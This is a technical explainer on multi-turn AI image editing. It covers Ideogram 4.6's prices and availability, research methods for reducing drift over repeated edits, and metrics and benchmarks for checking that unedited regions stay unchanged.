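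Of the four quality modes, the faster and cheaper ones produce less detail. In diffusion models, a faster mode usually takes fewer denoising steps, so the choice of mode may affect the background as well as the new content when no window protects the background. The choice matters less for anything the software copies.

### What an edit costs

Ideogram charges for each generated image, according to the quality mode and the output size. Anything larger than 2,048 by 2,048 pixels counts as 4K. These are the API prices for 4.6 on 30 November 2026, in US cents:

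| Mode | New picture from text, up to 2K | New picture from text, 4K | Precise Edit, up to 2K | Precise Edit, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.8 | not available | 0.8 | not available |
| Low | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| High | 10 | 20 | 22 | 60 |

Generate costs the same as Precise Edit when the request includes source images. Both cost more than generating an image from text alone in High, and in Medium at 4K. This is probably because they require more computation, since the source image's tokens can roughly double the length of the sequence. Ideogram adds no surcharge in the cheaper settings, so the prices don't directly measure the computation involved.

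A session of ten edits at up to 2K costs 8 cents in Very low, 30 cents in Low, 60 cents in Medium and $2.20 in High, the same as in version 4.5. The Very low rate is the 0.8-cent starting price that gen-ai.news reported when 4.5 launched. Version 4.5's price list applies that rate only to requests with a source image, but 4.6 also offers it for images made from text alone.

At 4K, which 4.5 doesn't offer for Precise Edit, ten edits cost 60 cents in Low, $2 in Medium and $6 in High. The price per pixel is lower than at 2K in every mode, but the whole session costs much more. A High edit at 4K costs 75 times as much as a Very low edit at 2K.

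Failed attempts add to the bill because Ideogram charges for every image it generates. If four out of five attempts are good enough to keep, ten successful edits take 12.5 attempts on average. The session then costs $2.75 in High at 2K and $7.50 at 4K. It is cheaper to test the wording in Very low and switch to High only once the instruction works. Three drafts for each of ten edits add 24 cents. If a draft becomes the source for the next edit, its errors will stay in the picture.

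The handbag photo comes back at 24.2 megapixels, although the model edits only a window of about one megapixel. If 4.6 accepts windows, a High edit costs 60 cents if Ideogram charges by the size of the returned file, or 22 cents if it charges by the size of the window. Version 4.5's highest rate for Precise Edit is 22 cents, so ten High edits of the handbag photo should cost at most $2.20 there. For small changes to very large photos, version 4.5 may be cheaper, and its window is documented.

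Ideogram also resells other companies' models through the same API, including Google's Nano Banana Pro. That model costs 13.4 cents per image at 2K and 24 cents at 4K, for both edits and new pictures. Ten edits cost $2.40 with Nano Banana Pro at 4K, compared with $2 with Ideogram 4.6 in Medium and $6 in High, its best mode.

App users pay in credits, which cost one cent each without a subscription. The Plus plan costs $20 a month, or $15 a month with yearly billing, and includes 2,400 priority credits, enough for ten full sessions of ten High edits at 2K or four such sessions at 4K. Subscribers also get unlimited slow credits, which put their requests in a slower queue, but Ideogram excludes AI-powered editing from that queue, so these credits are of little help to someone who mainly wants to edit photos.

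Developers can have ten requests in progress at once by default, so a shop can work on ten product photos in parallel. A single session is no faster, because each edit has to wait for the previous result.

### Where the model is available, and under what licence

Ideogram 4.6 is available in Ideogram's app and through its API. Ideogram also provides a command-line program for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants use outside tools. An assistant could in principle carry out a series of edits this way, but the user would still have to check each result.

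Other platforms may take longer to add a new version. A week after 4.6 came out, Picsart offered 4.5 and its Precise Edit endpoint from 0.8 cents but did not yet list 4.6. Ideogram lists Replicate, Runware, Together AI and others as platforms that use its technology, but does not say which of them carry the latest model. A customer using one of these platforms should check which version it offers and whether it passes on the mask and window fields. Without those fields, the background is protected only by the model's tendency to leave it unchanged and by any automatic copying.

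Ideogram has shown no sign of releasing open weights for 4.5 or 4.6. In early December, Ideogram described only 4.0 as having open weights, and its links to GitHub and Hugging Face led to that model's release. The commercial licence covers what Ideogram calls "Ideogram 4 public weights". A company can buy it online at a price that depends on how many images it makes each month, or negotiate an enterprise agreement. The licence doesn't include the hosted API, which a company has to pay for separately.

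Anyone can load the 4.0 weights with a few lines of code, using the software described in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. For the best results, the documentation recommends sending each prompt to Ideogram's hosted service, which expands it into a JSON caption. A company that runs the model on its own computers may therefore still depend on an outside service, unless it expands its prompts locally.

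Ideogram hasn't released weights for any model newer than 4.0, so companies can't run Precise Edit on their own machines. To use it, a fashion company would have to upload confidential photos from an unreleased campaign to Ideogram or a reseller. The open version of 4.0 only makes new pictures, so it isn't a substitute. A company that has to keep its files in-house would need another open-weight editor, and could crop, edit and paste by hand to protect the rest of the photo.

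## How can a model be trained to stay stable over many edits?

Developers can train an editing model on pictures it has already edited, so that it learns to handle its own errors. Most models train only on clean source images, but from the second edit of a session onwards, their input is their own output. Developers can also train a model on cleaner examples of long sessions, or reward it for leaving the background unchanged.

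The methods described here all come from research groups outside Ideogram. In its release note for Ideogram 4.5, reproduced in Releasebot's *Ideogram Release Notes* (2026), Ideogram promises less drift over multi-turn edits but names no training method. It is unknown whether Ideogram uses anything similar.

### The identity-edit experiment

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) tested editing models with an identity edit, an instruction to leave the picture as it is. They told the models to "Make everything unchanged" and fed each result back in with the same instruction, so any change was an error, as in Wang and colleagues' tests. The pictures drifted measurably at every turn, and different models showed similar damage.

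Zhao and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The errors in a single output may be too small to see, but they make it unlike the pictures in the training data. The model handles it slightly worse than a clean photo, so the next output differs even more from the training data.

It is hard to train a model on whole editing sessions and correct it according to the final picture, although this is the obvious remedy. Few such sessions are available, and the training would take a great deal of computation. With 30 denoising steps per edit, the program would have to trace an error in the tenth picture back through 300 steps.

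### MT-OPSD: learning from damaged copies

Zhao and colleagues' method, multi-turn on-policy self-distillation (MT-OPSD), avoids both problems. "On-policy" means that the model trains on pictures it has produced, and "self-distillation" means that its teacher is a copy of the same model.

The program puts a clean photo through several identity edits. The result should show the same scene, so any difference from the original is damage. Real edits would not work as well because the program couldn't separate the damage from the requested changes.

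Training then alternates between two tasks. In one, the model receives the damaged picture and has to leave it unchanged. Write *x(k)* for the latent of the picture after *k* identity edits, *ε* for the noise and *z* for the noisy mixture of the two. The loss is

L(identity) = ‖v(student; z, damaged picture, "change nothing") − (ε − x(k))‖²

The training target is the damaged picture rather than the clean one, because Zhao and colleagues found it too hard for the model to undo several rounds of damage in one edit. They only train it not to add more.

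In the other task, the model has to carry out a real instruction on the damaged picture. The teacher receives the same instruction with the clean photo, and the student has to match its prediction:

L(edit) = ‖v(student; z, damaged picture, instruction) − v(teacher; z, clean picture, instruction)‖²

Suppose four identity edits have given the street photo a slight yellow cast. The student turns the handbag burgundy in the yellowish version, while the teacher makes the same edit in the original. The student gradually learns to edit the yellowish photo as if it were clean. The teacher's prediction serves as the target, so training doesn't require a finished picture of a burgundy handbag.

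Training starts with two identity edits per photo. The program adds another once the average pixel has stayed within 9 or 10 grey levels of the original for ten relevant training steps in a row. The number levelled off at about four. The student can replace the teacher if it does better on a separate set of 23 ten-edit sessions, and this replacement usually happens once or twice.

The method needs only about 2,000 images with instructions. To test it, Zhao and colleagues built LME-Bench, a set of 100 sessions with ten edits each. Six edits in every session are local, such as adding a ball, and four affect the whole picture, such as repainting it in oils. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each result. A session counted as completed if all ten edits scored at least 7 out of 10 for both following the instruction and preserving the rest. It counted as collapsed if two results in a row showed clear visual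 damage.

| Model | Sessions completed, before | Completed, with MT-OPSD | Sessions collapsed, before | Collapsed, with MT-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3 | 44 | 55 | 2 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 15 | 52 | 61 | 3 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 12 | 38 | 25 | 4 |

The best closed models were still well ahead, with 96 completed sessions for GPT-Image-2 and 91 for Nano Banana Pro.

Both training tasks were necessary. Without the editing task, Qwen-Image-Edit completed no sessions and collapsed in 80. Without the identity task, it completed 49, slightly more than with the full method, but it changed things it hadn't been asked to change. For example, a chef's face became a different face over ten edits. The model's score on a benchmark of single edits also fell from 4.49 to 3.88.

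#### How well do the results hold up?

GPT-4o helped to choose the teachers during training and also scored the benchmark, which may have favoured MT-OPSD. *ACEdit*, which comes from a team with a competing method, repeats the test on FLUX.2-klein-base with Google's Gemma 4 as the judge. In this repeat, MT-OPSD completed 10 sessions, against 9 for the untrained model, but still reduced collapses from 47 to 16. Both judges' results indicate that MT-OPSD prevents severe damage, but they differ on how often the trained model gets all ten edits right.

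For a product meant mainly for local edits, simple copying could also achieve much of what retraining does. Emu Edit, an older method, restores any pixel that an edit has barely changed, and Ideogram's automatic copying might use a similar threshold. On a benchmark of five mostly local edits, Emu Edit raised Qwen-Image-Edit's success rate from 24% to 49%, while retraining with MT-OPSD raised it to 51%. On LME-Bench, where a change of style affects nearly every pixel, Emu Edit completed only 13 sessions, compared with 44 for MT-OPSD.

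FreqEdit feeds fine detail back in without retraining. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the number of completed sessions for all three models and did worse than no correction on the mostly local edits. Liao and colleagues had reported large gains, but on earlier models, and the method's settings may not transfer well to newer ones.

### ACEdit: a teacher that sees the original

MT-OPSD trains on damage from identity edits, but a real session also changes the picture's content. *ACEdit*, published a month later, describes a method that trains on sequences of ten real edits. The student starts from a clean image and applies each instruction to its own previous result, as it would in use.

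It is hard to know what to compare those results with. Even a finished example of every edit would not help much, because an edit can have many valid outcomes. If the student puts the handbag's gold clasp slightly further left than the example does, the later examples no longer match the student's picture.

ACEdit's teacher therefore receives the clean original and all the instructions so far as one combined request, without any of the student's earlier results. After the third edit, for instance, the request might be for a burgundy handbag with a gold clasp and no bicycle in the background. A user can do the same by hand by going back to the original file and requesting all the edits at once.

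A third model, the auxiliary editor, trains on the student's results and so learns what they typically look like, faults included. The program adds noise to the student's latest result, *x*, and has the teacher and the auxiliary editor each predict the clean picture from it. Both receive the original image and the combined instructions. Training then pulls *x* towards

x + (x(teacher) − x(auxiliary)) / mean|x − x(teacher)|

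If the student's pictures tend to be too yellow, the auxiliary editor's prediction will also be too yellow, while the teacher's will not, so the difference between the two predictions points away from yellow. This makes the method well suited to repeated editing, because errors that always go in the same direction do the most harm in long sessions.

The training needs little data or compute. The team used 96 generated images with ten local edits each to train FLUX.2-klein-9B, a model that needs only four denoising steps. Training took about 4.4 hours on a single Nvidia B200 processor. The teacher was the slower, undistilled version of the same model.

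For the main test, the team wrote 252 sequences of ten local edits on real photographs. The table gives results after the tenth edit. Gemma 4 scored quality, consistency and instruction following from 1 to 5, and the LPIPS figures cover only the background outside the edited objects.

| Model | Quality | Consistency | Background LPIPS (lower is closer) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
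| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 2.73 | 3.03 | 0.351 | 3.31 |
| with FreqEdit | 2.83 | 3.18 | 0.331 | 3.39 |
| with Emu Edit | 2.90 | 3.32 | 0.264 | 3.29 |
| with ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 0.254 | 3.38 |

The judge gave the untouched source photographs an average of only 3.57 for quality, so 3.19 is better than it looks. Emu Edit came close on the background measure, but in one example it left pale, blocky patches on a garage wall after removing ten objects.

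MT-OPSD scored only 1.29 for consistency in this test, compared with 1.08 for its base model. The comparison with ACEdit is not quite fair, because MT-OPSD ran on the undistilled model and produced 512 by 512 pixel images, which the team then enlarged.

#### What the teacher and the student should see

The most informative experiments changed each model's inputs. When the teacher also received the student's previous result, consistency fell from 3.85 to 2.81, below the untrained model's score. A good editing model preserves whatever the instruction doesn't mention, so the teacher also preserved the damage in the student's result.

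Giving the student the original photo had the opposite effect. Consistency rose to 4.08, but instruction following fell to 2.80 because the model started to undo earlier edits. For example, a stool it had painted yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth.

Training on sequences of five edits produced only about a third of the gain in consistency that training on sequences of ten did. But MT-OPSD's improvements lasted for ten edits, even though its training rarely went beyond four rounds.

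#### Where ACEdit helps less

On LME-Bench, ACEdit completed 53 of the 100 sessions and its base model completed 49, a difference that could be due to chance. ACEdit had a clearer lead after five and eight edits. The base model collapsed in only four sessions, so the new training had few collapses to prevent. The undistilled version of the base model completed only 9 sessions under the same judge, so the choice of model and sampling procedure mattered far more here than the new training.

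The finding that edits can replace content without degrading a picture comes from a 40-edit session with the untrained FLUX.2-klein-9B. Starting from a picture of a dog in a living room, the team replaced the dog with a cat, the living room with a beach, the cat with a dog and the beach with a living room. They ran this cycle ten times, and the last picture still looked clean. But each cycle produced a different dog and a different room, so the session doesn't show whether a model can preserve a particular dog. It is also only one example, judged by eye.

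Some failures have little to do with drift. In one sequence, a model told to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added, both before and after the new training. ACEdit makes a model more stable but no better at understanding instructions. The team leaves much longer sessions to future work.

### MTEdit: cleaner sessions to learn from

A developer could also train a model on ready-made editing sessions, if enough good ones existed. Developers usually make them by running a strong closed model repeatedly on its own output, but the later pictures then contain drift, and the new model learns from damaged examples.

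*MTEdit* describes a way to avoid this. A closed model, such as GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, receives a source image and a description of four successive edits. It draws all four results at once, as panels in a two-by-two grid on a 4K canvas. The bottom-right panel shows all four changes without the model having reprocessed a finished picture four times.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discards the failed canvases and writes an instruction for each step from one panel to the next. Software then cuts out the panels, each about 2K in size, and aligns them. For an eight-edit session, the fourth panel becomes the source image for a second canvas, so the session reuses an output as input only once instead of seven times. The finished dataset contains 500,000 sequences with an average of 5.38 edits.

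The team used the same 5,000 cases to compare the two ways of making eight-edit sequences. The score, from 0 to 5, is the average of two learned measures of image quality.

| How the sequence was made | After edit 1 | After edit 4 | After edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEdit canvases | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.27 |
| GPT Image 2, one edit at a time | 4.28 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Nano Banana 2, one edit at a time | 4.32 | 4.24 | 3.70 |
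| Seedream 5.0 Lite, one edit at a time | 4.30 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

The canvas score stayed between 4.27 and 4.30 throughout. These figures describe the training data, not a trained editor. They measure only how good the pictures look, so a sequence in which the woman gradually became someone else could still score well.

The closed models' decline also varies between benchmarks. On the team's separate benchmark of 100 eight-edit sessions, Nano Banana 2 still scored 4.20 after the last edit and GPT Image 2 scored 4.17. That benchmark uses different pictures and instructions, which evidently make a large difference.

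A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The team had Nano Banana 2 produce 10,000 sequences in each way, from the same images and instructions, and trained the same model on each set. After eight edits, the model trained on canvases scored 5.06 out of 10 for instruction following and 4.22 for image quality, compared with 4.26 and 3.96 for the other model. So cleaner data produces a more stable editor, although the difference in instruction following is modest.

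#### Using the history of the session

The team's final model, Qwen-Image-MTEdit, improved much more. After eight edits it scored 7.45 for instruction following, compared with 3.17 for its base model. But part of the gain may come from the architecture, which the team also changed so that the model could use all the earlier pictures and instructions in a session.

Zhao and colleagues tested VINCIE, an editor trained on sequences from videos, on LME-Bench. It completed 47 sessions when it saw the whole history, including the clean source, but only 9 when it saw just the latest picture.

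In use, however, the history consists of the model's own imperfect pictures. *AnchorEdit* (2026) describes artificially damaging earlier pictures with noise, blur and compression during training. When the damage increased with each turn, the success rate over ten edits was 52.9%, compared with 49.7% when the damage was constant. MTEdit's canvases contain no such damage, so its training includes few of the model's own mistakes.

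MTEdit has other limits. It depends on closed models, whose makers' terms may restrict how others use the results. Content sometimes leaks from one panel into another, and a three-by-three grid gave noticeably worse pictures. The team expects that sequences of around 24 edits could start to drift again, since they would need six canvases in a row.

### CoCoEdit: a reward for leaving the background alone

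A model that does less damage in each edit should stay stable over more edits. *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that damage with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from their scores. The paper tests only single edits, so the benefit over a long session is plausible but unproven.

Earlier projects of this kind used a vision-language model to score the edited pictures. Wu and colleagues found that such scores barely reflect small changes in the background. They had Qwen2.5-VL compare the non-target regions of 100,000 image pairs and checked its scores against PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely two images match pixel by pixel. The correlation was only 0.039. A model trained only on these scores is therefore not rewarded for preserving the exact background.

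CoCoEdit therefore adds a direct comparison of pixels outside a mask:

r(similarity) = ½ · SSIM + ½ · min(PSNR / 40, 1)

SSIM is another similarity measure, based on local brightness, contrast and structure. The judge's score makes up 80% of the reward and the similarity 20%. When Wu and colleagues weighted them equally, the model stopped editing altogether, because that was an easy way to get a high reward.

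The reward is a single number for the whole picture, so it can't tell the model where it went wrong. Two further terms in the loss, called regularisers, use the mask to supply this information. Write *d* for the distance between the latents of the output and the source:

L = max(0, d(non-target region) − 0.001)

L(target) = max(0, τ − d(target region))

The background term penalises high-reward attempts for any difference outside the mask beyond a tiny tolerance, while the target term penalises low-reward attempts for changing too little inside the mask. The threshold *τ* adapts to the edit because removing an object changes far more pixels than altering a pose.

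The training set contains about 40,000 images with instructions and masks, which AI models drew and checked. It doesn't need to include finished edits, because the model learns from its own attempts. After training, users don't have to supply a mask.

Wu and colleagues also added masks to two existing benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, which until then had relied on a vision-language judge alone. AI models outlined the objects to be edited, the software enlarged the outlines slightly, and people corrected the mistakes. The pixel comparison leaves out changes of style or tone, added objects and other edits without a clear target region. These are the results for Qwen-Image-Edit on GEdit-Bench:

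| Training | Editing score (0–10) | Background PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.560 | 19.488 |
| Judge's score only | 7.739 | 18.236 |
| Plus similarity reward | 7.731 | 20.152 |
| Plus background term | 7.693 | 22.623 |
| Plus target term (full CoCoEdit) | 7.754 | 22.283 |

Training on the judge's score alone improved the edits but made the background worse, while the full method improved both. The increase from 19.5 to 22.3 decibels means the typical pixel error fell from about 27 grey levels to about 20. FLUX.1 Kontext improved less, from 24.2 to 25.3 decibels. Thirty volunteers who ranked the results for 100 images also preferred CoCoEdit to the untrained models and to earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

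An error of 20 grey levels is still large for a background that should not change, and copying the pixels would remove it. CoCoEdit also doesn't protect texture inside the target region. Recoloured clothes sometimes lost their folds and fabric patterns, and Ideogram's customer would notice similar damage to the leather of the burgundy handbag.

### What each method needs and gives up

The table compares what each method requires and how it affects single edits. The scores in the last column come from different tests, so they show only the change within each row.

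| Method | Training material | Teacher or judge | Masks | Single edits, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-OPSD | About 2,000 images with instructions | A copy of the model; GPT-4o helps to select better copies | No | Editing score 4.51 → 4.49 (Qwen-Image-Edit) |
| ACEdit | 96 images with ten instructions each | The undistilled version of the model, plus an auxiliary editor | No | Loss of visual quality 0.41 → 0.18 |
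| MTEdit | 500,000 sequences from closed models | None during training | No | Instruction following 8.89 → 9.74 |
| CoCoEdit | About 40,000 images with instructions | A vision-language model as judge | In training only | Editing score 7.56 → 7.75 (Qwen-Image-Edit) |

None of the methods makes single edits much worse, and most make them better. ACEdit's figure measures only how good the picture looks, so the model may still follow instructions slightly less well. By the same measure, MT-OPSD was slightly worse than its base model, with a loss of 0.75 compared with the base model's 0.68. CoCoEdit, which trained only on local edits, slightly lowered FLUX.1 Kontext's score for style changes on one benchmark, from 3.31 to 3.29.

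The larger sacrifices appeared when training favored preservation too heavily. CoCoEdit's model stopped editing when similarity made up half the reward, ACEdit's student undid earlier changes when it could see the original, and MT-OPSD failed without its editing task. A developer therefore has to reward change in the target region as well as stability elsewhere, and test for both.

For a company that already has a good editor, ACEdit looks like the cheapest to try, since it needs few images and little computing time. CoCoEdit took about four days to train on eight processors, plus a second machine for the judge, and MTEdit used 32 processors to train its final model. A company could also combine CoCoEdit's training, which makes errors smaller, with training on damaged pictures, but nobody has published a test of this combination. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over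 to an editor that works at 4K, because MT-OPSD and CoCoEdit trained at 512 by 512 pixels and ACEdit at 1,024 by 1,024.

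## How can one measure whether the rest of the image was left alone?

The basic method is to compare the edited picture with the original, pixel by pixel, outside the target region. The result can mislead because an average over millions of pixels can hide a ruined face, and a model can get a perfect score by returning the original unchanged.

### Pixel measures and perceptual measures

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding colour values. PSNR converts it to decibels:

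PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The largest possible difference between two 8-bit colour values is 255. A peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6 grey levels, 30 decibels to about 8, and 20 decibels to about 25. Two identical pictures have a mean squared error of zero and an infinite PSNR.

Suppose an edit makes every pixel of the handbag photo 5 levels brighter. The MSE is 5² = 25, and the PSNR is about 34 decibels. If the edit instead leaves 99% of the photo unchanged and changes the remaining 1% by 50 levels, the MSE is 0.01 × 50² = 25, so the PSNR is the same. Most people would overlook the slight brightening, but 1% of this photo has the same area as a square about 490 pixels a side, big enough to contain the woman's face. A map of the differences, or a separate score for the worst small block, would distinguish the two cases.

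Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the pictures in small overlapping windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two pictures. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1.

SSIM is better than PSNR at picking up lost texture. For example, a patch of leather might have an average brightness of 100 and a grain that varies by 10 levels (one standard deviation). Brightening the patch by 5 levels gives the same MSE as fading the grain to half its strength (25), and therefore the same PSNR, but SSIM is 0.999 after the brightening and 0.86 after the fading. The SSIM score for a whole picture is an average over windows, though, so damage to 1% of the photo can lower it no further than about 0.98.

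LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal values at several layers. Its developers weighted those values to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original. It reflects visible differences better than PSNR, but it can't be used to prove that pixels are identical.

### Why the target region has to be left out

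An intended edit can hide unwanted background changes when PSNR is measured over the whole photo. If a recoloured handbag fills 2% of the photo and its colour values change by 100 levels, the PSNR is 25.1 decibels with an unchanged background and 25.0 with a background that has drifted by 2 levels. With the handbag masked out, the same drift lowers the PSNR from infinity to 42 decibels.

*Direct Inversion* (Ju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIE-Bench, a benchmark with such masks. It has 700 images and covers ten types of edit. Each image comes with an instruction, descriptions of the picture before and after the edit, and a hand-drawn mask. The software calculates PSNR, MSE, SSIM and LPIPS outside the mask. It also measures how well the picture matches the new description, both overall and inside the mask. *Consistent-Inversion* (Lu, Guo and Guo, 2026) still used PIE-Bench to test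 a newer editing method, and the CoCoEdit team has since added masks to two other benchmarks.

Averaging PSNR over many pictures can also mislead, because an average of decibels gives less weight to the worst pictures, which are the ones a customer would complain about. With one common editor, Ju and colleagues' method reached an average background PSNR of 27.2 decibels, but its average MSE corresponds to only 24.8 decibels.

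### EdiVal: tracking what nobody asked to change

PIE-Bench tests single edits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, extended the idea to three edits in a row and automated the masks. A vision-language model lists the objects in a photo, and an object detector draws a box around each one. The software then keeps track of which objects no instruction has touched. After each edit it calculates

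content consistency = ½ · (background similarity + average similarity of the untouched objects)

Both similarities compare the current picture with the first one. The background excludes the boxes of all objects that have appeared so far, and the software stops scoring the background once an instruction replaces it.

Chen and colleagues compare regions using DINOv3, a network that turns an image into numbers describing its content and texture. They prefer it to pixel differences because moving an intact object by a few pixels can produce a large pixel error. The two kinds of score correlated strongly. However, a faint colour cast may barely affect DINOv3's numbers, so a test of exact preservation also needs a pixel measure.

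The benchmark uses 572 photos and 16 models, none of them from Ideogram. These are some of the results after the third edit:

| Model | Sessions with all three edits carried out (%) | Content consistency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 41.6 | 85.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 40.1 | 88.5 | 59.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 38.6 | 88.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 38.4 | 75.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 22.6 | 78.0 | 41.9 |
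| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 16.6 | 90.2 | 38.7 |

FLUX.1-Kontext-dev had the best consistency of all 16 models but carried out all three edits in only one session in six. The combined score is the square root of the product of the other two scores, so a model that returned every photo untouched would score 0. With an ordinary average, it would score 50, almost the same as Qwen-Image-Edit's score.

A visual quality score can't replace a consistency score, because changes nobody asked for can also make a picture look better. GPT-Image-1 tends to beautify pictures, which may please some users, and so a single edit raised the average photo's predicted appeal from about 4.4 to 6.7.

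### GEditBench v2 and its trained judge

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, instead trained a model to judge consistency. Their benchmark, published in March, contains 1,200 requests, each for a single edit, based on what real users had asked for online. It covers 23 tasks, including translating the text in a picture, editing charts and an open category for requests that fit no other.

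The judge, PVC-Judge, receives the original, the instruction and two edited versions, and chooses the version that better preserved what should have stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues use pairs because vision-language models match human judgements more often when comparing two pictures than when scoring each one. To train the judge, they used seven editors to produce about 180,000 pictures. For local edits, software separated the edited region from the rest and scored each part with suitable measures. After a colour change, for example, it compared only the lightness of the edited object, so that the new colour didn't count as damage. Pairs with a clear winner became training examples. For edits to the whole picture, Gemini 3 Pro chose the winners.

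Experts then compared 3,506 other pairs by hand. PVC-Judge agreed with them in 81.8% of cases, compared with 73.1% for the model it was built from, 76.9% for GPT-5.1 and 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It agreed more often on colour changes (87.0%) than on size changes (72.4%). It is reliable enough to rank models over hundreds of requests, but not to decide whether an edit left the rest of a single photo unchanged.

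The benchmark turns the choices into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. GPT-4o judged instruction following and visual quality, and PVC-Judge judged consistency. The overall rating combines all three.

| Model | Instruction following | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 | 1,096 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,030 | 1,089 |
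| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 | 1,071 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 1,083 | 1,019 | 1,039 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 1,095 | 972 | 1,038 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 | 979 |

GLM-Image ranked first for consistency but last for following instructions. Jiang and colleagues call this the "under-editing" trap, in which a model preserves a lot because it changes little. GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions best but ranked second from last for consistency, yet it led the human-preference leaderboard the team used for comparison. Only Nano Banana Pro came close to the top on both measures. The 16 models tested again included none from Ideogram.

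Making a single model's edits more consistent can also weaken its instruction following. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GRAG, a method for keeping edits local, on Qwen-Image-Edit. Consistency rose from 90.1 to 93.3, but instruction following fell from 70.8 to 67.3. The paper's own method, which identifies where the edit belongs and keeps the rest of the latent close to the source, raised consistency to 94.4 without weakening instruction following.

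### Agent Banana: a rising score on a drifting picture

*Agent Banana* (February 2026) describes an editing system and a benchmark for large pictures. The system protects the background much as Ideogram's context window does, except that the software chooses the area. A language model, the planner, breaks a vague request into single steps. A second, the executor, finds the object, crops it out at full resolution, has an image model edit the crop and blends it back into the picture. It then checks the result and retries if the edit failed.

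The system can add, remove, replace or adjust something, or undo an earlier step. It saves a short description of each version and a link to the previous one, so it can go back without keeping every image in the language model's input. It depends on a capable planner. When the much smaller Qwen-3-8B replaced GPT-5-mini, the system often produced commands that its tools couldn't read.

The benchmark, HDD-Bench, consists of 96 sessions of three edits each, on pictures of about 11.8 megapixels. Each session starts with a human-checked list of the main objects and their colour, size, material and shape. Every instruction changes certain entries in the list, so the correct state after each edit is known without a reference picture. A model then describes the edited picture in the same form. The share of correct entries gives one score for the objects that should have changed and another for those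 that should not.

To find the background, the software measures how much each pixel differs between the images before and after an edit. It splits these differences into a low and a high group with Otsu's method, a standard technique for this, then treats the pixels in the low group as background and calculates PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on them.

| Model | Background PSNR (dB) | Background SSIM | Instruction following | Object consistency |
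|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Banana | 28.4 | 0.84 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26.6 | 0.72 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| ICEdit | 29.2 | 0.80 | 0.595 | 0.687 |
| GPT Image 1 | 19.2 | 0.54 | 0.882 | 0.727 |

Agent Banana preserved the background better than Nano Banana Pro but followed instructions less well. Some of its lead over other models comes from resolution, because the team enlarged the output of models that can't produce 4K. ICEdit had the highest PSNR, although it often failed to make the edit and altered other objects.

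Otsu's method makes the PSNR hard to interpret because the mask depends on the edited image. Suppose a wall covering a fifth of the background drifts by 40 levels and the rest of the background by 2. With a mask drawn in advance, the PSNR is 23 decibels. Otsu's method groups the wall with the edited object and excludes both, which raises the PSNR to 42 decibels.

Over the three turns, this background PSNR rose steadily for several of the other models, even as their images drifted further from the original. The team suggests that a model changes the background less with each edit as the background comes to match the model's usual style. This is a hypothesis, but simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose the original background differs from the model's preferred version by 20 levels, and each edit closes 30% of the remaining gap. The three edits would then change the background by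 6, 4.2 and about 2.9 levels, so each change would be smaller than the last while the total difference from the original grew to about 13 levels.

| Edit | Change from previous picture (levels) | PSNR against previous (dB) | Distance from original (levels) | PSNR against original (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 32.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 10.2 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 25.8 |
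| 10 | 0.2 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 22.4 |

By the tenth edit, a comparison with the previous picture shows almost no change, although the background has lost nearly all of what made it different from the model's usual output.

Every picture in a session therefore needs comparing with both the first image and the previous one. Comparison with the first image measures the total drift, while comparison with the previous one shows which edit caused it and whether the model carried out the latest instruction. *AnchorEdit* gives its judge all three pictures for this reason. In LME-Bench, the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, the judge compares each result only with the previous state, so slow drift might not lower the score as long as the picture still looks good.

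### A test to run on Ideogram 4.6

Anyone with access to the API can test Ideogram 4.6 with 20 photos of at most 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, saved as PNG files. In each photo, the tester chooses a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that contains several objects to edit and something that no instruction will mention, such as a face or a line of text. The tester then writes ten small instructions for each photo that concern only the objects to edit. Before the first edit, the tester draws a mask around everything that each instruction should change, including shadows and reflections. The masks are only for scoring, because sending them to Ideogram would restrict the edits and spoil the test.

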